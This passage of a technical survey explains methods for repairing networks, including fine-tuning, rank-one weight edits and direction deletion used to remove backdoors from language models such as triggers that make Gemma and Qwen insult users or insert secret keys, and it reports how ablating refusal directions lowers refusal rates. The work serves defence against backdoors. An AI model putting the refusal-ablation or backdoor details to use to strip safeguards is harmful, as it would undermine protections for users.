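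Retraining the last layer can only reweight features that the network already has. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with images that joined a simple digit to a photograph of a car or truck. When the digit predicted the label perfectly, they could not recover the vehicle features well. They also tried to make ImageNet classifiers rely less on an object's texture and more on its shape. Retraining the last layer on images with altered textures raised the share of decisions based on shape from 21.4% to 34.0%, whereas training the whole network on those images gave 81.4%. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) examined the method on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and concluded that it can improve worst-group accuracy but leaves the classifier susceptible to shortcuts.

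Later work suggests that the examples matter more than the choice of layer. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) investigated why the method had seemed to help even when the new data were as unbalanced as the old. They varied the ratio of rare to common groups from 0.05 to 1, both in the original training data and in the data for the last layer. Retraining gave significant gains over ordinary training only when the new data were better balanced than the old. On Waterbirds and on CivilComments, a set of online comments, the worst-group accuracy of a retrained network had a correlation above 0.9 with that of a network trained normally on data with the same balance.

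Hill and colleagues' measurements did not support the explanation they had expected, that training squeezes the features of each class towards a single point dominated by the common groups. They still recommend last-layer retraining when information about the groups is expensive, because the method requires that information only for the small second dataset.

This fits the toy model. If x₁ and x₂ are the frozen features, then w₁ and w₂ are the last layer's weights. Balanced data contain both ordinary inputs and inputs where the shortcut is misleading, so training on them leads to the weights (1, 0).

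It also helps explain why last-layer retraining did badly in Lubana and colleagues' tests. They trained the new layer on images without boxes, so nothing in the data penalised reliance on a box. Presumably some of the frozen features responded both to an object type and to its usual box, and the new layer inherited the shortcut by using them.

Transforming the frozen features may also help. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) is about whitening, which makes features uncorrelated and gives them equal variance. A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on frozen features, much like a new last layer.

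### Choosing other layers

The best layer to train depends on how the new data differ from the original training data, and it is not always the last. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned one block of layers at a time on small datasets. The first block worked best for blurred or otherwise corrupted images, a middle block for new varieties of familiar classes, and the last layer for the shortcuts in Waterbirds and CelebA. On CelebA, fine-tuning only the best block scored 86.2%, compared with 82.2% for fine-tuning the whole network. For both shortcuts, the fine-tuning data contained equal numbers of examples from each group, so some examples contradicted the shortcut.

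A more controlled test supports training only the faulty part of a network. Lee and colleagues added random noise to the weights of one block in a CIFAR-10 classifier and then tried to repair it. When the noise was in the first block, training that block alone restored accuracy to 92.5%, compared with 87.8% for training the whole network and 33.7% for training only the last layer.

They also propose a way to choose the layers automatically, which gives a higher learning rate to layers whose gradients are larger relative to their weights. This matched or outperformed ordinary fine-tuning on all seven datasets used to compare methods. For a backdoor, however, this ratio would not necessarily be higher on clean examples in the layers that respond to the trigger, so an owner without triggered examples would have little to guide the choice.

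### Fine-tuning as an editor

Researchers proposing new ways to edit language models have often compared them with fine-tuning, which performed worse. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, which Yang and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, attributes much of this poor performance to training on one fact at a time.

To see what went wrong, researchers split 1,000 facts into five groups and tracked the model's accuracy on each. At the end of training under the old procedure, the model answered correctly for 96% of the last group but only 51% of the first. When training cycled through all the facts instead, accuracy reached at least 97% in every group.

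A second fault was training on one example per step. The gradient from a single example is erratic, and following it damaged unrelated abilities. After Yang and colleagues corrected only the order of training, an edited Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters averaged 39.3% on a set of general tests, down from 57.3% before any edits. Computing each step from a batch of examples restored much of the lost performance.

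They then tested training at 160 combinations of layer and component in the Llama model. The model could learn the new facts from training at almost any location, but some locations led to more damage. The safest choice was usually one of the two large weight matrices in the feed-forward part of a late layer. Training all the parameters, or several layers at once, worked poorly.

With these corrections, fine-tuning outperformed six specialised editors. On 3,000 question-and-answer edits to the Llama model, it succeeded on 99.0%, compared with 66.7% for the best competing editor, and the model's average score on general tests was 57.0% afterwards. Across three models and three datasets, fine-tuning beat the runner-up by an average of 33.7 percentage points.

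However, the new knowledge did not always carry over when the prompt was worded differently. On one dataset, which puts irrelevant text before the question, a fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 model gave the new answer to only 11.8% of prompts. With MEMIT, an editing method that changes many facts at once, the figure was 40.9%. Yang and colleagues report that adding similarly altered prompts to the training data closes this gap. Fine-tuning to remove an unwanted behaviour could likewise work only on prompts much like those in the training set.

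Earlier work had suggested that fine-tuning was better than its reputation. In *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning* (2024), it matched or outperformed specialised editors on large sets of edits after two small changes to the usual procedure. One change was to compute the loss only on the words of the new answer, not on the question.

These results weaken any claim that an editor is better than fine-tuning if the evidence comes from the old procedure. They also show that "fine-tuning" is too vague a name for a baseline. On the same 1,000 facts and Llama model, one version rose from 3.8% to 90.5% when Yang and colleagues changed only the order of training. Another stayed at 0% because it trained only on the last token, or word fragment, of each answer. Researchers who compare an editor with fine-tuning need to state which version they used, the batch size, and which layers they trained.

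The correction applies less directly to the removal of a single behaviour. The old procedure failed mainly because later facts overwrote earlier ones, whereas all the examples of one backdoor require the same change. Some comparisons also fine-tune on only one example, as Santurkar and colleagues did when they corrected CLIP with a single labelled teapot. The order of training cannot matter with one example, so their finding that the model may associate the written word with the teapot remains valid. The choice of layer and learning rate could still affect such a comparison.

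A poor baseline can also make fine-tuning look better than it is. Xu and colleagues found that BackdoorBench never lowers the learning rate when training backdoored models for three of its sixteen attacks, which leaves those models with unusually low accuracy. Fine-tuning then raises their clean accuracy. To check this, Xu and colleagues applied fine-tuning and two related repairs to models with practically no poisoned training data and no working backdoor. Clean accuracy rose by an average of 1.84 points when the models had been trained on the schedule used for one of the three attacks, but fell by 0.78 points when they had been trained on the benchmark's standard schedule.

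## Rewriting one association with a rank-one edit

Training on ordinary and triggered examples together repaired the toy model because the ordinary examples kept w₁ in place. A rank-one edit can reach the same weights, (1, 0), from a single corrected example. It uses a statistical summary of the vectors that normally enter the layer instead of training on ordinary examples.

### A layer as a memory

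Editing methods treat a layer as a memory. Each input vector k is a key, and multiplying it by the weight matrix W gives its value, v = Wk. In the toy model, the key for the ordinary input is (1, 0), with value 1, and the key for the triggered input is (1, 1), with value 4.

Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, took this view from research on associative memories in the 1970s. Suppose that all the keys have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. The matrix

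W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + …

then stores every pair without error. Multiplying it by k₁ returns v₁, because k₂ᵀk₁ and all the similar products are zero. Storing another pair only takes another outer product, as long as the new key is at right angles to the old ones.

A layer with 512 inputs can hold only 512 such keys, and a real network processes far more distinct vectors, so its keys overlap. Changing the value of one key therefore tends to change the values of others. In the toy model, the two keys overlap because both have x₁ = 1, so lowering w₁ to correct the triggered output also lowers the ordinary output.

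### Deriving the edit

Suppose the owner wants the key k∗ to return the value v∗. A change ΔW to the weights achieves this if

ΔW k∗ = v∗ − Wk∗.

Many different changes satisfy this condition. The edit is the one that least disturbs the outputs for the stored keys k₁, k₂ and so on. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) writes the disturbance as the sum of the squared lengths of all the vectors ΔW kᵢ. The smallest disturbance follows in four steps:

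1. Let C = k₁k₁ᵀ + k₂k₂ᵀ + …, the sum of the outer products of the stored keys with themselves. If δ is one row of ΔW, written as a column, that row contributes δᵀCδ to the disturbance.
2. The row must also satisfy δᵀk∗ = e, where e is the matching entry of v∗ − Wk∗.
3. At the minimum, the gradient of the disturbance, 2Cδ, must point along the gradient of the condition, which is k∗. So δ = a·C⁻¹k∗ for some number a.
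4. Putting this into the condition gives a = e / (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗).

Stacking the rows gives the new weight matrix:

W′ = W + (v∗ − Wk∗)(C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ / (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗).

The added term is the outer product of two vectors, so the edit has rank one. The vector C⁻¹k∗ determines which inputs the edit affects and depends only on the keys. The desired value, v∗, affects only the other vector, v∗ − Wk∗.

For any other key k, the edit changes the output by

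(v∗ − Wk∗) × (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗).

The fraction is 1 for k∗ and should be close to 0 for ordinary keys. Multiplying by C⁻¹ helps because it shrinks the directions that many stored keys share and stretches those that few share. The edit then acts mainly through directions in which ordinary inputs have little or no component.

Bau and colleagues derive the same formula by solving a slightly different problem. They look for the matrix that stores the new pair exactly and minimises the error on all the old pairs. Because they assume that the original weights already minimise that error, the two problems have the same solution.

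### The edit in the toy model

The triggered key is k∗ = (1, 1) and its correct value is v∗ = 1. The model returns 4, so v∗ − Wk∗ = −3. Suppose the owner has recorded 100 ordinary keys, all equal to (1, 0). Their outer products add up to C, a matrix with 100 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere, which has no inverse. The owner can make C invertible by including the triggered key in the sum or by adding a ridge term, a small multiple of the identity matrix.

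With the triggered key included, C has rows (101, 1) and (1, 1), and C⁻¹k∗ = (0, 1), since multiplying C by (0, 1) gives (1, 1). The denominator k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗ is 1, so the edit subtracts 3 from w₂ and leaves w₁ unchanged, giving exactly (1, 0).

If C is computed from only the ordinary keys, with a ridge term of 1, it has rows (101, 0) and (0, 1), and C⁻¹k∗ = (1/101, 1). The edit now subtracts 3/102, or about 0.03, from w₁ and the remaining 2.97 or so from w₂.

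If C is the identity matrix, C⁻¹k∗ is k∗. The edit then splits the correction equally between the weights and gives (−0.5, 1.5), the same result as gradient training on the one triggered input. The results match because the gradient for a single input is always a multiple of that input.

| What C contains | Final weights | Ordinary output | Triggered output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ordinary keys and the triggered key | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
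| 100 ordinary keys and a ridge term of 1 | (0.97, 0.03) | 0.97 | 1 |
| The identity matrix | (−0.5, 1.5) | −0.5 | 1 |

All three edits correct the triggered output and differ only in C, so the statistics in C determine how precise the edit is. Poorer statistics make it less precise. For example, with 10 ordinary keys instead of 100 and the same ridge term, the ordinary output would fall to 0.75.

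The 100 keys serve the same purpose as the ordinary training examples in mixed fine-tuning, but they need no labels. The owner only has to run ordinary inputs through the network and record what enters the layer. An edit from "one example" still depends on this larger set of unlabelled inputs.

### From image generators to classifiers

Bau and colleagues developed the edit for image generators, networks that turn random numbers into pictures. They edited convolutional layers, which apply the same weights at every position in an image, so each position supplies its own key. They found that a single key often matches similar things in many pictures, so changing the value for that key can change a whole category of images.

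Real layers also contain non-linear steps, so the formula no longer gives the exact answer. Bau and colleagues keep the direction C⁻¹k∗ but find the other vector, Λ, by gradient training. They minimise

‖v∗ − f(k∗; W + Λ(C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ)‖,

where f is the whole layer including its non-linear steps. In practice, then, the edit is a tightly restricted form of training, with a target inside the network instead of at its output.

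In one test, Bau and colleagues removed an unwanted behaviour from a generator trained on photographs of churches, which had also learned to draw text resembling stock-photo watermarks. Before the edit, they counted 64 watermarks in the middle of the picture and 26 at the bottom among 1,000 generated images. They marked the text in ten images to find the direction for the edit. The target value came from an image whose watermark they had removed by switching off 30 of the layer's units. After the rank-one edit, 1,000 images contained no visible watermarks. Switching off the 30 units throughout had left six at the bottom.

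They also compared the method with fine-tuning by using each to replace church domes with spires. The table shows how many dome pixels changed as intended and how much the rest of the picture changed, measured by perceptual difference, where 0 means no change.

| Method | Dome pixels changed correctly | Change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning all weights | 41.2% | 0.36 |
| Training one layer without restriction | 80.7% | 0.29 |
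| Training one layer in directions computed from C | 92.0% | 0.02 |

The last row used ten directions instead of one. Choosing a single layer, with a target inside the network, accounts for much of the gain in effectiveness over fine-tuning, but most of the reduction in side effects comes from restricting the directions. On a second task, adding smiles to faces, fine-tuning all the weights produced slightly more smiling faces than the restricted method (85.8% against 84.4%), but it changed the rest of the face ten times as much.

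ROME, the method for editing facts in language models, uses the formula directly because it edits a plain weight matrix. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) give an example in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, where they change the model's location for the Space Needle from Seattle to Paris. The key is the vector that enters the matrix at the last token of "Space Needle", averaged over different preceding texts. They search for a value vector that makes the model answer "Paris" while changing its other predictions about the subject as little as possible. They estimate C from Wikipedia text.

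Santurkar and colleagues adapted the method of Bau and colleagues to classifiers in 2021. They calculate the edit from a pair of images, an original and a copy with one feature altered, and use no class label. The altered image supplies the keys that enter the chosen layer, and the original supplies the values that should leave it. The edited layer then responds to the altered feature roughly as it did to the original one.

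An image has one key for each position, so a rank-one edit cannot usually give every key its exact target. Santurkar and colleagues use the single direction that best represents the keys and minimise the total error over all of them. Bau and colleagues had used only the positions showing the feature of interest. For classifiers, using the whole image worked better, perhaps because including the unaltered parts helps preserve the layer's existing values.

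### Single-example tests against fine-tuning

Santurkar and colleagues first tried to make an ImageNet classifier recognise vehicles on snowy roads. They took one picture of a police van, replaced the road with a snow texture, and edited the last convolutional layer so that snow produced the same activations as road. They tested the edit on real photographs they had collected of seven other road-related classes in snow, such as fire trucks and school buses, with about 20 pictures in most classes.

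The edit reduced errors across several of these classes, although the training pair showed only a police van. Fine-tuning on the altered image did not help, whether it trained one layer or that layer and all later ones. On the 246 other pictures containing snow, the edit caused only the three new errors described earlier.

In the other test, Santurkar and colleagues photographed six household objects with a handwritten "iPod" label attached, then edited CLIP so that the word produced the activations of a blank patch. In one version, the training pair was a photograph of a labelled teapot and a copy with the word covered. In the other, it was a picture of a can opener with and without typed text. Both edits corrected all the errors the label had caused and did little harm to recognition of real iPods. Fine-tuning one layer corrected only some of the errors. Fine-tuning more layers corrected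 most of them but caused the damage already described.

Both test sets are small, but a larger experiment supports the same conclusion. Santurkar and colleagues used software to find features such as wheels or grass in images and redraw them in another style, such as wood or snow. They edited or fine-tuned a classifier with a few examples from one class, then tested it on images from other classes with the same altered feature. With only three examples, the edit often corrected more than 20% of the errors in those other classes. Fine-tuning improved accuracy on the class used for training but usually caused more errors than it corrected in the others.

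The fine-tuning baseline was fairly strong in one respect, because Santurkar and colleagues searched over layers, learning rates and numbers of steps for both methods. They also excluded settings that lowered overall accuracy by more than 0.25 percentage points. But the edit used both images of each pair, as well as C, which was computed from the keys of the entire test set, while fine-tuning used only the altered images and their labels. Labelled teapots alone do not show that the word should have no effect. The experiment compares two complete procedures, so it does not establish how fine-tuning would perform with the original images or with ordinary data added.

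The results also don't establish how much of the benefit comes from C. In the toy model, C accounts for all of it, because any change to a single row of weights has rank one. In a real layer, limiting the change to rank one is a further restriction. Santurkar and colleagues found that the edit worked much worse without this restriction, probably because the layer then overfitted the few training examples.

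In *Robustness of Edited Neural Networks*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) tested the rank limit without calculating C. They trained a low-rank change to one layer by ordinary gradient descent and tested it on tasks that included vehicles on snow. The edit was competitive with the full method, and they concluded that much of the full method's effectiveness comes from the rank limit alone. However, it held up less well than the full method when they corrupted the test images, for example by blurring them. C may therefore matter more for keeping an edit precise, which is its role in the toy model, than for making the edit work.

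### Rerouting a corrupted input

*Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (Yang et al., CVPR 2026) applies the edit to backdoors and shortcuts. The key k∗ comes from a corrupted image, and the value v∗ comes from a copy of that image without the trigger or shortcut feature. After the edit, the layer should respond to the corrupted image as it already does to the clean copy.

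Yang and colleagues argue that this kind of edit is easier than adding knowledge to a model, because the model already handles the clean image correctly. The edit only has to map the corrupted key to the value the model produces for the clean image. This differs most from ROME, which has to search for a value that expresses a new fact. The difference from the classifier edits of Santurkar and colleagues is smaller, because they also took their target values from the model's response to an unaltered image.

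The premise is usually sound for a backdoor, since a backdoored model still handles clean inputs well, but it can fail for a shortcut. The skin classifier of Nauta and colleagues recognised barely half of the benign lesions that had no patch beside them. If a classifier gets the cleansed photograph wrong, the edit will make it give the same wrong answer for the corrupted one. The networks that Lubana and colleagues trained with a box in every image had learned almost nothing about the photographs themselves, so their response to a clean image would not be a useful target for the edit.

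### Choosing the layer

Earlier classifier edits usually changed a late layer. When Yang and colleagues edited each layer of a ResNet-18 separately, the best choice varied with the dataset and the fault. They therefore estimate how much an edit to each layer would reduce the gap between the model's output for the corrupted image, x̃, and its output for the cleansed one, x. Their method relies on attributions, which divide a change in the output among the activations that contributed to it:

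1. The program moves step by step from x̃ to x and records the gradient of the output with respect to each activation.
2. It multiplies the average gradient for each activation by the total change in that activation. The products are the attributions.
3. For each layer, it combines the attributions with the edit direction C⁻¹k∗ and measures the size of the result.
4. It selects the layer with the largest score.

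Yang and colleagues justify comparing layers in this way by arguing that the attributions in every layer add up to the same total, f(x) − f(x̃). This is exact only if the activations change at a constant rate along the path, and non-linear steps in earlier layers can make that rate vary. Suppose an activation rises as t² as t goes from 0 to 1, and the output is the square of the activation. The output changes by 1, but the formula attributes only 2/3 to the activation. Yang and colleagues also use only two steps along the path in their experiments to save time. The score is best understood as a rough guide, and they call it a proxy.

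To test the guide, they edited every candidate layer of several networks and checked whether the score had picked the best one. It did so for 80% of the ResNet-18 networks, which have eight candidate layers, and 80% of the ResNet-34 networks, which have 16. Random choice would succeed about 13% and 6% of the time. For EfficientNet-B4, the score picked the best of 12 layers in half of the cases. These results are encouraging, but they come from only five networks of each ResNet type and even fewer EfficientNets. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) cites work on language models in which the apparent location of a fact barely predicted where editing would succeed.

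### Repeating the edit

One edit changes the activations in all later layers, so the best layer for the next edit may be different. Yang and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure. In each round, their program selects a layer, trains a rank-one edit there for a set number of epochs, and measures both the accuracy lost on a dataset and the remaining gap between the outputs for x and x̃. If the accuracy loss is within a fixed limit, the program keeps the edit and continues until the gap is small enough. Otherwise, it discards the edit and stops.

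The permitted drop in accuracy was 3 percentage points for backdoors, 7 for artificial shortcuts and 5 for the skin images. Checking this drop requires labelled data, even when the owner has only one cleansed sample. The final repair may consist of several rank-one edits in different layers, so the total change to the network need not have rank one.

### Whether C must contain the corrupted key

Yang and colleagues argue mathematically that the edit should preserve other behaviour better when it repairs a fault than when it adapts a model to new data. This depends on whether k∗ lies within the span of the stored keys, which is the set of all vectors that weighted sums of those keys can produce. If it lies outside, they argue, C contains no information about part of k∗, and the edit disturbs existing associations. A faulty model, however, has trained on both corrupted and clean inputs. They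 collect the keys from both in C, so k∗ lies within the span by definition.

This assumes that whoever repairs the model can put corrupted keys into C. Someone who downloads a backdoored model may have only ordinary inputs and perhaps one suspicious example, without the keys from the many triggered images used in training.

The lack of those keys is less of a problem than it seems from the argument. The proof splits k∗ into a part within the span and a remainder r at right angles to every stored key. Changing the weights along r does not change the output for any stored key. In the toy model, the stored keys are (1, 0) and the remainder is (0, 1), the direction that gives the perfect repair.

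Including k∗ in C does not change which edit is best, either. Every permitted edit must change the output for k∗ by the same amount, so including k∗ adds equally to the disturbance of each. In the toy model, the triggered key was useful because it made C invertible. If C already has a ridge term of 1, adding the triggered key still gives (0.97, 0.03).

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, deliberately use directions that the stored keys leave free. They multiply the change to the weights by a projection matrix P, chosen so that PK₀ = 0, where the columns of K₀ are the keys to be preserved. It follows that

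(W + ΔW P)K₀ = WK₀,

so the outputs for those keys stay the same. After 2,000 edits to facts in Llama 3, their method scored 67.9 for leaving other facts intact, compared with 51.6 for MEMIT, although the unedited model had scored 89.5.

The remaining damage probably occurs because Fang and colleagues treat directions with very little activity as if they were empty. They do this because ordinary keys in a real network rarely leave any direction completely free. *BetaEdit* (2026) measured the resulting changes to preserved knowledge and found that they grew as edits accumulated, often beyond those of MEMIT. Incomplete statistics pose a similar risk for a backdoor repair. If the owner's sample omits a kind of ordinary input that uses the direction r, the edit will change the output for that input, and the statistics in C won't show the problem.

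Adding other triggered keys to C can even do harm, because the edit then limits changes to their present, backdoored outputs. Suppose C contains the 100 ordinary keys and 100 copies of another triggered key, (−1, 1). Correcting the key (1, 1) now gives weights of (−0.2, 1.2). The ordinary output falls to −0.2, and the other triggered input still gives 1.4 instead of the correct −1. With one copy instead of 100, the weights are about (0.94, 0.06), so a small share of triggered keys does little harm. Yang and colleagues poisoned only 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images and 0.1% of the ImageNet ones. A common shortcut would put many more corrupted keys into C, in which case an owner may do better to calculate C from clean inputs alone.

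### How many examples the theory requires

Yang and colleagues also argue that adapting a model to a new kind of data requires many examples. They assume that the average squared error in estimating the new key from m examples is at most δ/m, where δ reflects how varied the data are. They conclude that getting this error below ε² requires at least δ/ε² examples.

Under the assumption, this many examples are enough, but fewer may do if the true error is well below its upper limit. For example, if δ = 1 and ε² = 0.01, the formula gives 100 examples. If the true error is 0.1/m, the assumption still holds, but 10 examples are enough. The snow experiment also suggests that adaptation does not always need many examples, since one synthetic image improved recognition of several kinds of vehicle.

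According to a companion result for repairs, training on both the corrupted and the clean image brings the model's output as close as desired to the target key, without a large dataset. The proof assumes that the training loss includes the distance between output and key, so a loss near zero implies a distance near zero. Standard classifier training compares predictions with labels and has no such term. The result also covers only images in the training set, so it does not establish that a repair based on one image will work on others.

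The better evidence for repairs from a single image comes from an experiment in which Yang and colleagues used one cleansed sample to reduce the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 from 99.94% to 1.34%.

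## Deleting a direction, a neuron or a single weight

A rank-one edit gives one internal pattern a new output. Deletion removes the part of the network that carries the behaviour, without specifying a replacement. This part may be a direction in activation space, a single weight, a neuron, or a pattern of changes spread over all the weights. Deletion works well only if the network uses that part for little else, so each method depends on an assumption about how the network stores the behaviour.

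### Deleting a direction

A language model passes information between layers through the residual stream, a running vector to which each layer adds its output. Two matrices in each layer write to it, one in the attention part, which combines information from different positions in the text, and one in the feed-forward part. Direction deletion changes these matrices so that they can no longer add anything along a chosen direction b.

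NEEDLE, the method of Kim and colleagues, estimates b for each layer in three steps:

1. The owner runs the backdoored model on the same prompts with and without the trigger, and averages the activations over all the tokens of the responses. This gives a triggered average μₜ and an ordinary average μₒ.
2. The difference μₜ − μₒ is a first estimate of the direction.
3. Removing the component of this difference along μₒ, and scaling the result to length 1, gives b.

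Removing that component makes b perpendicular to μₒ, so deleting b does not erase part of the average ordinary activation. Plain deletion then replaces each output matrix W with

W′ = W − b(bᵀW).

If z is the vector entering the matrix, the new output W′z is the old output Wz without its component along b.

Deleting a direction relies on the assumption that one direction in each layer carries most of the backdoor. Kim and colleagues found good support for this in two 4-billion-parameter models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3. For a backdoor that makes the model insult the user, plain deletion cut the attack success rate from 100% to 5.5% on Gemma and 2.5% on Qwen. They also decoded the directions into words, which on Qwen included "stupid" and "idiot" for the insult backdoor and "KEY" and "SECRET" for a backdoor that inserts a secret key into code.

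The direction has to be estimated from the whole response. When Kim and colleagues estimated it only at the last token of the prompt, attack success on Gemma stayed at 100%.

### When the direction overlaps with refusal

Plain deletion can damage a useful behaviour whose direction overlaps with b. Suppose that activations have two dimensions, that r = (1, 0) is the direction for refusing harmful requests, and that b = (0.6, 0.8). The component of r along b is 0.6, so deleting b from an output equal to r gives

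(1, 0) − 0.6·(0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, −0.48).

The refusal component has fallen from 1 to 0.64.

Kim and colleagues measured the overlap in real models as the length of the part of b that lies in the span of a set of refusal directions. The overlap is 0 if b is perpendicular to all of them and 1 if b lies entirely in their span. The table gives averages over the edited layers.

| Backdoor behaviour | Gemma, one refusal direction | Gemma, four | Qwen, one refusal direction | Qwen, four |
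|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulting the user | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.59 |
| Inserting a key into code | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Refusing the request | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.86 |

An owner who checked only the main refusal direction would have missed much of the overlap, particularly for the insulting backdoor.

*Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible* (2024) gives an earlier remedy, which is to remove some or all of the useful direction from the unwanted one and then delete what is left. In the example, full removal leaves (0, 0.8), and deleting that direction does not affect r. But an output equal to b becomes (0.6, 0), which still has a component of 0.36 along b.

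NEEDLE removes the whole component along b and keeps every component along the protected directions. Let R be a matrix whose columns are the protected directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, and let u = b − R(Rᵀb) be the part of b perpendicular to all of them. The smallest change to W that meets both conditions gives

W′ = W − u(bᵀW) / ‖u‖².

This works because u has no component along any protected direction, while its component along b is exactly ‖u‖². In the example, u = (0, 0.8) and ‖u‖² = 0.64, so an output equal to r becomes

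(1, 0) − (0.6 / 0.64)·(0, 0.8) = (1, −0.75).

Its component along b is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, and its component along r is still 1.

The constrained edit changes the output more than plain deletion does. Plain deletion moved r by 0.6, and the constrained edit moved it by 0.75. If the overlap is s, the constrained change is 1/√(1 − s²) times as large as plain deletion. That factor is about 2 for an overlap of 0.86 and about 7 for 0.99, and it grows without bound as b approaches the protected subspace. If b lies within that subspace, u is zero and no edit can meet both conditions, unless W's output already has no component along b. The additional change goes into unprotected directions, such as the second coordinate in the example.

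### Four refusal directions and many layers

Kim and colleagues protect four directions because refusal seems to depend on more than one. The main direction comes from the difference between the average activations on harmful prompts that the model refused and those it answered. To find the other three, they pair refused and answered responses and take the directions along which the differences within each pair vary most.

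To check that these directions matter, they removed them from Gemma's activations at one layer while it responded to 128 harmful requests that it had refused before. The refusal rate fell from 95.3% to 48.4% without the main direction and to 18.0% without all four. Random changes as large as removing all four also had some effect, but left the rate at 56.3% or higher.

The result may depend on which responses the owner compares. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a reference direction from the difference between refused harmful prompts and answered harmless ones. A direction computed from harmless prompts alone, comparing those refused with those answered, had an average cosine similarity of only 0.39 with the reference direction, where 1 would mean the same direction. Protecting one kind of refusal may therefore leave another unprotected.

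The constrained edit preserves what a matrix writes along the refusal directions for any given input. Editing an earlier layer changes the inputs to later ones, however, so their refusal components can still drift. NEEDLE therefore edits layers 12 to 34 in order and corrects the drift in each layer before moving on:

1. The program applies the constrained edit to both output matrices.
2. It runs the partly edited model on stored prompts and responses, and measures how far the four refusal components have moved from their original values.
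3. It fits a linear map that predicts the missing amounts from the vector entering the feed-forward output matrix.
4. It adds this map to the matrix, using output directions that restore the refusal components and have no component along b. In the two-dimensional example, that output direction is (1, −0.75).

The matrix's input vector has more entries than there are stored examples, so many maps would fit the examples perfectly. Ridge regression selects one by penalising large coefficients.

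Most of the benefit comes from protecting four directions. For the insulting backdoor on Gemma, plain deletion raised the share of harmful responses by 14.0 percentage points. The increase was 11.6 points with one protected direction, 6.7 with four, and 5.8 with the full method, which also corrects for drift. The correction prevented only about seven harmful responses on the 749 test prompts. Editing every layer from 1 to 34 eliminated the backdoor, but the average loss on tests of general ability rose from 0.2% to 4.1%.

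### Triggers without a convenient direction

NEEDLE outperformed the fine-tuning methods on average, but it was least effective against the backdoor that makes the model refuse. Attack success after the repair was 11.5% and 15.5% for two triggers on Qwen, compared with 2% or less for the backdoor that produces insults and zero for the one that inserts a key.

Here the usual estimate of b mostly measures refusal, because the triggered responses are refusals and the ordinary ones are not. Kim and colleagues reduce this problem by pairing the triggered and untriggered versions of each prompt with the same ordinary response, so that the difference in activations reflects the trigger rather than the wording of a refusal. If a backdoor uses the model's normal refusal mechanism, the owner still has to choose between removing the whole backdoor and protecting that mechanism.

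A trigger may also have no consistent direction. In *Kill it with FIRE*, Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026) tested whether triggers have one in image classifiers. They calculated the average shift that a trigger causes in a layer's activations, then subtracted it from the activations of triggered images while the network ran. At the best layer, which depended on the attack, this brought accuracy on triggered images within one percentage point of clean accuracy for over half of the combinations of attack, dataset and network.

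The worst result came from an attack that creates a different trigger for each image. On a set of traffic-sign images, accuracy after subtraction was 84.1%, compared with 97.5% on clean images. Ahlers and colleagues did not edit the weights, but direction deletion depends on the same regularity, so it would presumably also work less well against such triggers.

Deleting a direction also does not stop a model from producing the behaviour in another way. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) found that further fine-tuning could largely reverse a direction edit's effect on behaviour while restoring an average of only 0.4% of the edited direction.

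### Editing a single weight

A much smaller deletion is possible if the unwanted feature reaches the classifier's decision mainly through one connection. Hakemi, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization*, treat a shortcut as a fictitious subclass. In Waterbirds, for example, "water background" becomes a hidden subclass of "waterbird", and the aim is to make the classifier forget it. The method has three steps:

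1. The owner copies the classifier and trains a new last layer on the copy, with the shortcut feature as one of the classes. The other layers stay frozen.
2. A program scores each connection in this last layer. The score is high if activations and gradients on the connection are large for the fictitious class, and higher still if few other classes activate it.
3. The owner changes the weight of the top-scoring connection in the original classifier.

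Let w be the vector of weights leading to one output, and wⱼ the weight to change. Its new value is

−(‖w‖² − wⱼ² + 1) / wⱼ.

Hakemi and colleagues choose this value because it makes the new decision boundary perpendicular to the old one. They argue that a well-trained classifier can then no longer use the connection to tell classes apart.

In the toy model, a perpendicular boundary is not enough to make the classifier ignore the feature. With weights (1, 3), the formula changes w₂ from 3 to −2/3. The triggered output becomes 0.33 instead of the correct 1, so the trigger still affects it, but in the opposite direction. The formula also replaces smaller weights with values of larger magnitude. A w₂ of 0.1 would become −20, and a feature that had hardly mattered would dominate the output.

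In practice, Hakemi and colleagues move the weight only a fraction of the way to the new value. In the toy model, 82% of the change brings w₂ to zero and gives the ideal weights (1, 0). The best fraction was 13% for Waterbirds and 65% for CelebA. They find it by trying different fractions, and consider one too large if average accuracy falls sharply or a different group becomes the least accurate. Their comparison lists the method as needing no group labels, but this check requires knowing the accuracy of each group.

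The results are strong for such a small edit. Besides Waterbirds and CelebA, Hakemi and colleagues used MetaShift, where a classifier tells cats from dogs against unfamiliar backgrounds. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with averages calculated from the reported gaps between average and worst-group accuracy.

| Dataset | Worst group before | Worst group after | Average before | Average after |
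|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 75.3 | 93.2 | 99.7 | 95.1 |
| CelebA | 48.8 | 84.9 | 95.9 | 90.3 |
| MetaShift | 62.1 | 78.3 | 72.9 | 78.4 |

On Waterbirds, the edit did about as well as retraining the last layer. It did better on MetaShift, where retraining reached only 72.8% in the worst group, and worse on CelebA. Hakemi and colleagues attribute the weaker CelebA result to more intertwined features. Finding the right weight also required training far more than one weight, because the copy needed a complete new last layer.

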